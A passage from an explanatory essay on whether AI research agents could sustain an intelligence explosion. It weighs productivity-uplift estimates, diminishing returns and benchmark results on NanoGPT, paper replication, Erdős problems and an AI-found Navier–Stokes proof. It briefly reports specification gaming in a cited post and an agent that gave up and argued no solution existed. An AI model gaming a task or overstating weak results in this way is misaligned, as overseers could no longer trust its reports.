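The 9 per cent figure is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues assume no uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Studies at the time had not shown convincingly that AI sped up engineering, and one controlled study found that it slowed experienced developers down. Anthropic's engineers later reported, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, is roughly a factor of four.

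Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would imply only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. Productivity gains on engineering tasks also overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research needs computing power as well as labour. The calculation is also imprecise because it combines the uplift from a survey about one model with the index score of another.

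An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If, hypothetically, uplift had grown from nothing to 1.4-fold over the first eight points and then to fourfold over the next eight, the gain per point would have risen from 4 to 13 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

To replace such guesses, they suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. That would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to vary the amount of AI labour, and the cheapest would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

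### Whether the human return applies to agents

The calibration combines people, agents and experimental compute into a single quantity of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes all three interact in the same way with existing ideas, which lets them use the history of human research to predict what agents will do. But the calibration cannot help settle whether agents face the same depletion of ideas as people, because it assumes that they do.

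The assumption could be wrong in either direction. In the apple-picking model, the agents' return falls as they search, and by the time it is half the human return, the threshold has risen from 15 to 31 per cent.

However, if part of the measured β reflects the time people spend learning, copied agents would have a higher return than people. For a gain of 9 per cent per point to be enough, human learning would have to account for about 44 per cent of β. That share seems high for a field as young as AI, where newcomers can reach the frontier within a few years, but no one has measured it.

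### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in a September 2026 guest essay on Noah Smith's blog. He argues that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

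With a gain of 9 per cent and a threshold of 15, the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger to reach the threshold. But the same calibration gives a gap like Naam's if uplift applies only to labour and labour is a third of research spending. The table below keeps the return to research at 1 and the index gain at 16 points.

| Uplift from AI | Shortfall if uplift applies to all research | Shortfall if it applies only to labour |
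|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 2-fold | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4-fold | 7 times | 22 times |

A shortfall of 5 to 10 times is therefore quite plausible but, for the same reason, uncertain. A return to research of 2 would halve every figure in the table, and a recent rise in uplift per point would lower them further.

Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does research. In data OpenAI published on its own research tasks, its models succeeded 80 per cent of the time without human help only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Naam extrapolates from benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol should achieve that success rate on tasks that take a person about four hours. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

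The trend in these data matters more for r than the level. Naam reports that the July figure was similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days, as on METR's tasks, the July figure would have been about 60 per cent above that average. A flat horizon on real research would undermine Tadepalli's high estimate for the return on capability, which relies on METR's trend. But researchers may have given better models harder work, and seven months is a short period.

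Naam's estimate concerns the condition for sustained acceleration, which is easier to meet than the condition for infinite growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Infinite growth would require the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last months. In response to this kind of objection, Forethought argues that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs, so long runs would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

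In his introduction to the essay, Smith calls Naam's case cogent but notes that it rests on many assumptions, and he remains undecided. He doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an intelligence explosion.

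## Controlled tests of AI research agents

Researchers can test whether agents run into diminishing returns sooner than people do by giving both the same problem and comparing their progress as the budget grows. Estimates drawn from human research cannot show this. RE-Bench, a benchmark from November 2024, made the comparison on seven problems in machine-learning engineering. People and agents worked under time limits, and a program scored the results. According to METR (2026), agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

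Agents also gained little from extra time on PaperBench, a test that OpenAI introduced in April 2025. AI systems had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code, and a grading program checked the results against more than 8,300 criteria. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, OpenAI's o1 model scored 24.4 per cent after 12 hours and 26 per cent after 36. Switching to control software that stopped the model from finishing early had helped more, raising its 12-hour score from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent.

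### Why long tasks favour people

Part of the explanation may be that an agent's costs rise faster than a person's as tasks get longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the time experts need for a task with the number of tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent uses. The comparison covered 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes an expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task.

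The table converts these rough figures to dollars, assuming people earn $150 an hour and work 40 hours a week, and using an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens.

| Time a person needs | Cost of the person | Tokens | Cost of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | $2.50 | 1,000 | half a cent |
| One hour | $150 | 1 million | $5 |
| One week | $6,000 | 1 billion | $5,000 |

The agent is 500 times cheaper than a person on the shortest task but only slightly cheaper on the longest. Doubling the length of a task more than triples the number of tokens the agent uses. If that pattern continued, people would become cheaper on tasks not much longer than a week. If tokens also cost a tenth as much, that point would move to tasks of about four months.

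AISI also found that small token budgets can make agents look less capable than they are. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25 per cent when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. One cybersecurity task takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. On a medical benchmark, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget.

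Newer models benefit more from large budgets, so the crossover has been moving. There is similar evidence from real research tasks at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete such tasks on their own:

| Time a person needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate on the longer tasks rose from 57 per cent of their rate on the shorter ones in March to 76 per cent by October. This is a reason to doubt that agents have stopped improving at real research, as the flat figures in Naam's September essay seemed to suggest. But these are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

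### Putting a price on the crossover

METR proposes to measure the crossover in money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress on a problem as people would with the same budget. Agents make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Unlike a time limit, a budget can include the cost of running the model and of the computing power for its experiments.

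METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight processors. Participants have cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The contest is cheap to run and resembles part of real AI research, though its models are far smaller than commercial ones. One training method invented for it is now widely used.

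To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Six of their records had taken about 24 hours each and reduced training time by 9.8 per cent in total. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58 per cent because the model had underestimated the two contributors' hours. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, or about $2,500. The true figure is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out most of the time people spend reading and thinking between records.

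METR then let six AI models work alone for up to five days, with up to $10,000 each. They started from a March 2026 record training time of about 86 seconds. Because training times vary by chance, METR tested every claimed improvement at least 40 times. All the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster. At $2,500 per 1 per cent, people would gain about 4 per cent for $10,000.

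The expenditure horizon was zero for the two weakest models, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. In terms of wages, the highest figure is about 22 hours of human work. That is less than either of the estimates Cunningham and Shetty gave for agents in March 2026, which were about a week and around a month. The result depends heavily on what human progress costs:

| Cost of a 1% gain by people | Expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon of GPT-5.5 |
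|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR expects the gain at the crossover to be more stable than the amount of money at that point. This holds if human progress costs more than METR assumed, since quadrupling the human cost raises the gain for Opus 4.8 only from 1.3 to 1.4 per cent. If human progress costs less, the gain drops to 0.12 per cent because people overtake the agent almost immediately. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, so the more stable case is more likely.

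The agents used their money inefficiently. They had 32 processors available throughout, and experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. Better software could therefore make the same results much cheaper, but METR doubts that it would raise the maximum gain. The changes the agents chose to try limited their gains. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the program, mostly by recombining a few settings. The maintainer of the contest described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes that account for 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which he considered the best idea of the batch.

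These figures apply only to agents working alone. A person using an agent could do better than either alone.

### Questions without an automatic score

Agents have done best when a program can score their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that agents have outperformed human comparison groups at training small language models and at improving the software that runs automated experiments. Wen and colleagues (2026) had several agents work in parallel on ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents did better than people who had limited time.

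Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues developed a "shadow evaluation" to test research that cannot be scored automatically. They took one central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model has seen. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

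The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1. They were impressed by the literature reviews and the first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas. But the experiments used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and the conclusions went beyond the evidence. Before the test, the team's median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

Lack of money did not limit the agents. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, each around 40 per cent of the budget. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, decided to write a paper arguing that no solution existed. The agents' own reviewing software never recommended acceptance in about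 15 rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It did find a realistic dataset, but its paper still made no new contribution. Longer reasoning seemed to help more than extra time. In pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without reasoning produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing.

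This is good evidence that these agents could not do the work alone, but weaker evidence of how they compare with people. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Nobody tested what a person could do in six days for $3,000, so a crossover cannot be calculated. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and the agents had no option to report failure.

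Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that the team's leaders are known to be sceptical of explosive AI progress. They expect agents to bring rapid gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing AI systems more efficient, but not to accelerate AI research in general. The next models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Anthropic's more capable Fable 5, whose abilities in advanced AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited.

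### Running many agents at once

A company could run a thousand agents on the same problem and keep the best result, in case some give up too early. In an October 2026 essay, Naam argues that this brings very small gains on hard problems. He reviews experiments with groups of agents and concludes that a group's ability to solve harder problems grows, at best, with the logarithm of the number of agents. At that rate, going from 10 agents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In some experiments, the gains shrink faster or stop.

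Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume much better returns. Naam points out that Eth and Davidson's illustrative model has twice as many researchers producing twice as many papers, which corresponds to a λ of 1. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. Naam shows how much more effort it takes to double output when λ is lower:

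| λ | Increase in effort needed to double output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 0.2 | 32-fold |
| 0.1 | 1,024-fold |

Logarithmic returns to adding agents would eventually stop a feedback loop from accelerating. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 50 per cent more research than the last and doubles the number of agents, but each doubling of agents raises the pace of research only by its original amount. The pace then goes from 1 to 2 to 3, while the work required goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. The second and third doublings of efficiency each take three-quarters as long as the first, but the fifth takes about as long as the first and the eleventh more than five times as long.

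Naam also cites OpenAI's records, in which researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, the exponent is about 0.1. But experiments also need computing power, which may have limited how many researchers could run. The agents may also have made each experiment more useful, so the ratio is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

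Test scores can also exaggerate how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a test has 100 problems. Each agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 40 easy problems, has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 30 hard ones, and cannot solve the other 30. Several agents try every problem independently, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of them succeeds.

| Agents per problem | Problems solved |
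|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 43 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 70 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds fewer solved problems than the last, and the score can never exceed 70. The score levels off because the test runs out of problems the agents can solve, not because they interfere with each other. With an endless supply of new problems, a thousand agents could work on different ones and solve about a thousand times as many as one agent. Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster. The disagreement is about whether AI progress depends on many separate improvements or on a few breakthroughs that no copy can make.

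The calculation also assumes that there is a way to recognise a correct answer. A program can do this in the NanoGPT contest, but not for the questions in the shadow evaluations. AI reviewers rejected both of those papers, which is encouraging, but they weren't also given a good paper, so we don't know whether they can tell good papers from bad ones. If they can't, a company that runs a thousand agents still has to pay people to read all the papers those agents write.

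In a larger experiment, 936 agents worked for 12 weeks, exchanged 9,500 messages and published 936 studies, mostly on language models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 20 per cent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89 per cent of recent human papers. Without human direction, the agents kept returning to small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. Their studies scored higher than human papers on rigour and clarity.

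The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because people choose which of their projects to publish, while nearly every agent published a study. If the 20 per cent figure holds for all 936, the agents still produced nearly 190 studies with something new. Whether that was worth the money depends on what the studies cost and how many of the new ideas were useful, neither of which the percentage measures. But the clustering suggests that larger groups of current agents would partly repeat each other's work.

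### Whether the agent or the problem runs out

A plateau in an agent's results could mean that few improvements remain or that the agent cannot find them. The NanoGPT contest helps distinguish the two because people kept improving the same program. METR found that the human effort needed for each 1 per cent gain stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β close to zero over that range. In July 2026, the human record was still ahead of the results from the two best agents. More improvements therefore existed, and the agents plateaued mainly because they could not find them.

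The human record also shows signs that easy gains were running out. Early in the contest, each 1 per cent gain cost only about $200, because contributors were importing techniques others had already developed. According to METR, an original change takes roughly eight times as much effort per 1 per cent gain as an imported one. The contributors METR interviewed also felt that good ideas were getting rarer, but their growing skill made up for it. METR doubts that human returns would stay so steady over a wider range.

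Earlier agents may have made some of the easy improvements before METR's test began. METR (2026) had earlier found that four records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and considered the agents' contributions relatively shallow. METR tried starting from an older version of the program, which agents had not yet improved, but found that some models had already seen later solutions in their training data. A good test therefore has to start from a version that agents have not already improved, but that is recent enough that they have not seen later solutions.

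Comparing models on the same problem can also help, because if a stronger model keeps improving a program after a weaker one stalls, the problem was not exhausted. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in training an image-recognition program. The post reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not add new ideas to the best existing solution. When they started from an older solution, they improved it mostly by shortening the training schedule. Fable 5 did introduce new ideas.

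The AI company Prime Intellect found equally large differences in a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of time. The human record was 2,600 steps, down from 3,290. Several models worked for up to nine days without internet access, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. They chose better experiments and were less easily misled by noise. But no model invented a fundamentally new method. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, with about 10,000 runs, agents were good at combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving. Better models can therefore postpone a plateau, but these experiments don't show that they could keep making progress indefinitely by themselves.

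Researchers can also test agents on problems where a better solution is known to exist. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents the problem from a research paper, withholds the paper's method and treats the paper's result as an approximate upper limit. If an agent stalls below that result, further improvement was still possible. Researchers could then give the agent a short hint about the missing method. If it succeeds, it lacked the idea, and if it still fails, it probably lacks the skill to carry the idea out.

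The clearest test would have others continue from the point where an agent stalled. The likely results depend on the cause:

| Who continues | The run got stuck | The model reached its limit | The problem is nearly exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the model | Progress resumes | Little progress | Little progress |
| A stronger model | Progress resumes | Progress may resume | Little progress |
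| People | Usual human pace | Usual human pace | Slower than usual |

Another group of people would have to start from the original program to establish the usual pace, and the researchers would have to assign people to the groups at random. The apple-picking model predicts that people who take over from an agent will make the same proportional progress as they would have made without it. METR estimates that each 1 per cent gain in the NanoGPT contest takes a contributor 16 hours, so a 40-hour week would normally produce a gain of about 2.5 per cent, for $6,000 in wages. Individual contributions vary a lot, so a reliable comparison would need many weeks of work, but it would still cost very little compared with the research budgets that companies are now handing over to agents.

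## What agents have found on open problems

People had worked on many real problems before agents tried them, so anything the agents found was something people had missed. The way the agents' gains tapered off gives some idea of how much more there was to find. These cases are messier than controlled tests because few had fixed budgets and most failed attempts remain unknown.

### Programs that people had already tuned

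The best public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. The biggest original idea was Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training that is now widely used. In October 2024 it cut training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

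The agents' contributions to four of these records look small compared with Muon. Cunningham and Shetty put one contribution, replacing slow loops with calls to a faster library, at about 1.2 per cent, and another, merging two operations on the chip, at about 0.9 per cent.

But Muon is a misleading comparison, because it was only the third record, set when training still took half an hour. According to METR, training time fell by 57 per cent between the 19th record and the 82nd. Each record cut it by about 1.3 per cent on average, so an agent that cut it by 1 per cent did nearly as well as the typical human contributor. People kept inventing new methods, which account for a third of the later records, while all four agent records applied or adapted existing ones. Even so, if agents invented new methods as often as people, there would be a 20 per cent chance of finding none in four records.

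Agents may also have joined too late to show what they could do. By then, people had already used most of the obvious techniques. Techniques copied from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques made it another 3 times as fast, and inventions only another 1.6 times. Current agents are best at applying known techniques, so they might have made much of this progress themselves if they had started in 2024.

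It is hard to tell during such a contest how much improvement is left. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had thought the contest was saturated after a 15-fold improvement in about eight months, but the record then fell by another fifth. Agents have also found things that people overlooked. One called Station noticed that the compiled program had for months been ignoring one of its settings.

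More recent agents may be finding larger gains. In a June 2026 social media post, Wang (2026) credits AI work by a group called Recursive_SI with cutting the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, or about 3 per cent. That would be twice the best result in METR's test, but the post is weak evidence, and it is unclear how much humans contributed.

In the version of the contest that counts training steps, agents and people have overtaken each other. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents lowered the record to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people. Their best run relied on a method a person had just published, which the agent found only because staff restarted it and it then checked the latest human submissions. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents made no progress. People later reached 2,600 steps.

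The best agent in the company's later round reached 2,726. Results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* show how the agents' gains tapered:

| Model | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day after that | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 6.1 days |

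Fable 5 needed more than a week to match what it had gained on its first day.

### Gains where fewer people had looked

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune nanochat, a program for training small language models. He had already tuned the program by hand. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent in this project, called autoresearch, tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by about 11 per cent. On average, each successful change took about 35 attempts and gained roughly half a per cent.

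Karpathy considered the gains real but not ground-breaking research. Some changes adjusted numerical constants, and another kind changed the random seed, which is unlikely to help with any other program. The totals don't show whether successes became rarer towards the end. An agent gained 11 per cent on a program that mostly one person had tuned, while METR's agents gained at most 1.5 per cent on one that dozens of people had competed to improve. This is only weak evidence that human effort had used up the easy improvements, because the measures and the models both differ.

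Google's AlphaEvolve found improvements to the company's own computing systems that Google already had strong reason to look for. It uses language models to write many variants of a program, keeps those that score best and builds on them. Google reported in June 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel used in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster (a kernel is a small program that does heavy calculations on a chip). AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide.

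The 23 per cent kernel speedup probably shortens training by much less than 23 per cent. If the kernel accounts for 5 per cent of training time, for example, the reduction is only about 1 per cent. The 0.7 per cent saving, though small, could be worth a great deal of money because the total is enormous, but it is a one-time saving. Google's figures are also end results, so they don't show how quickly the gains tapered.

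Other optimisation results fit the idea that the size of a gain depends on how much work people had already done. An agent made one program for analysing networks 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematical library. On a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, an AI method called TTT-Discover beat the best human versions by just over 15 per cent. The engineers who set that task thought it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better.

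### The easiest Erdős problems

Mathematics has a larger stock of unsolved problems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting on a website in 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 1,217 problems on the site in September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved. They range from questions that almost nobody had worked on to central problems of entire fields.

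The mathematician Terence Tao has described AI's early successes here as clearing the easiest problems from a long tail. In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quoted in April 2026, he said that AI had helped solve about fifty problems, that some six hundred remained, and that people were now working through them one or two at a time. He compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres and, when let loose in a mountain range, soon reach the top of every low wall. He expected that the next big advance in the models might get them over a few more walls.

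Tao also pointed out a weakness that could make the agents' returns diminish faster than people's. Mathematicians who fail to solve a problem often leave behind a partial result that helps the next person. The AI tools either succeeded or failed, and they were very bad at identifying useful intermediate steps, so a failed attempt left the next agent no better off.

Many of the early solutions give little evidence about whether AI can do what people cannot. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that many of these problems were obscure until the website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But they make an exception for three famous problems that had been the subject of many papers. One is the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, which an OpenAI model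 disproved in May 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom call the AI solutions to these three problems a watershed, and the problems do not seem to have been easy for people.

### Sixty-eight hard problems with a fixed budget

To measure how often AI can solve such problems, Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the unsolved Erdős problems that he considered most interesting and difficult. The resulting set, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours.

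A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom initially priced Astra's tokens too low, so its failed attempts actually cost more than $540 each. A larger budget still didn't help.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and it solved three more problems.

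| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | n/a |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, including the failures in the fixed-budget run, and the next three cost more than $60,000 each, also including failures. The number of solutions per dollar fell steeply, although part of the extra money went into solving the same problems again.

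The last row suggests that repeating attempts with the same model would not have achieved much more. If the average chance of success had been even 2 per cent, the chance of failing 172 times in a row would have been about 3 per cent. Much larger budgets might have led to more successes. Some attempts may also have failed because the model found a proof but could not write it in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the disproof depended on.

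More of the problems were still solvable. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs from a stronger OpenAI model. The number solved had more than tripled within two months. This fits Tao's prediction that progress would stall and then resume when a better model arrived, though the new model solved more problems than his prediction suggested.

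### The Navier–Stokes proof

The strongest evidence that agents can solve more than easy problems is the solution to a Millennium Prize Problem that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems. This one concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This counts as a solution under the official rules, but the proof doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without such a force.

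OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found the proof. OpenAI gave all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions to groups of agents running on an unreleased model. One of the easier questions was a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

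On these figures, Navier–Stokes took up to 176 times as much agent time as Euler. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's researchers estimated the cost at millions of dollars. Nobody has published what 1,000 agents would have achieved, so the result doesn't show how much the larger group helped. But it is evidence against the view that extra copies of a model cannot produce a breakthrough.

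It also suggests that agents have become better at using partial results, which Tao had described as a serious weakness. The Euler solution was an intermediate step, and OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. People played an important part by choosing the easier problem, recognising that its solution made Navier–Stokes promising and concentrating the agents there.

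OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw this work before it was published, and that the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two researchers' use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the dispute raised doubts about whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished work.

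The proof has passed Lean's checks, which makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The written proof is 166 pages long, and Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted the proof by then, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

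### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They include claims about some of the best-known questions in mathematics and computer science, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the results are correct, they are harder to attribute to luck than a single proof would be, and the model could solve many problems with little computing power.

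Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but they include only problems that someone noticed very quickly. The true share could be much higher, especially among the results without a Lean proof.

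OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians, which has not endorsed the findings. The best outside check so far is probably the overlap with FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose those problems before the release, so OpenAI could not have picked them to make its model look good. Bloom also judged that each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of these problems, but the proofs cover only a small part of the 722 manuscripts and don't show that the most famous claims are correct.

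### Ideas that people passed over

Agents' solutions to Erdős problems mostly seem to rely on ideas that people could have found but had passed over, rather than ideas beyond human reach.

Problem 74, for example, concerns networks that become two-colourable after a few links are removed, meaning that two colours are then enough to give linked points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could require infinitely many colours, however few links had to be removed. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if the number of removed links grows slowly enough with the size of the network. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary. Astra's six solutions seem to contain three distinct arguments, and the cheapest solution cost $47. Since the problem has several short solutions, it was presumably within human reach, and mathematicians may have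 missed them because they trusted Erdős's guess.

The solution to problem 1 also went against his expectation. The problem asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if all their subsets have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra constructed sets in which it is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n. The construction uses linear algebra, and Bloom reinterpreted it in terms he found more natural. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, but they could follow Astra's solution.

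Some problems may have stayed open only because nobody had tried a capable model on them. After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by Astra in August 2026, thezvi relayed a report in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable had both since proved one of them in their ordinary chat interfaces. However, knowing that a problem has a solution is a useful hint. Without that hint, Sol and Fable 5 solved none of Bloom's 68 problems, not even the one that Astra solved for $47. Progress therefore depends on the model's capability as well as on someone trying it on the problem.

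Agents may have an advantage where a solution requires knowledge from several fields. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a technique from a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. A person would have had to know both subjects well, a difficulty known as the burden of knowledge. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems. The agent's discovery used up one of the remaining ideas but also made others easier to find, an effect that the basic apple-picking model of depletion leaves out.

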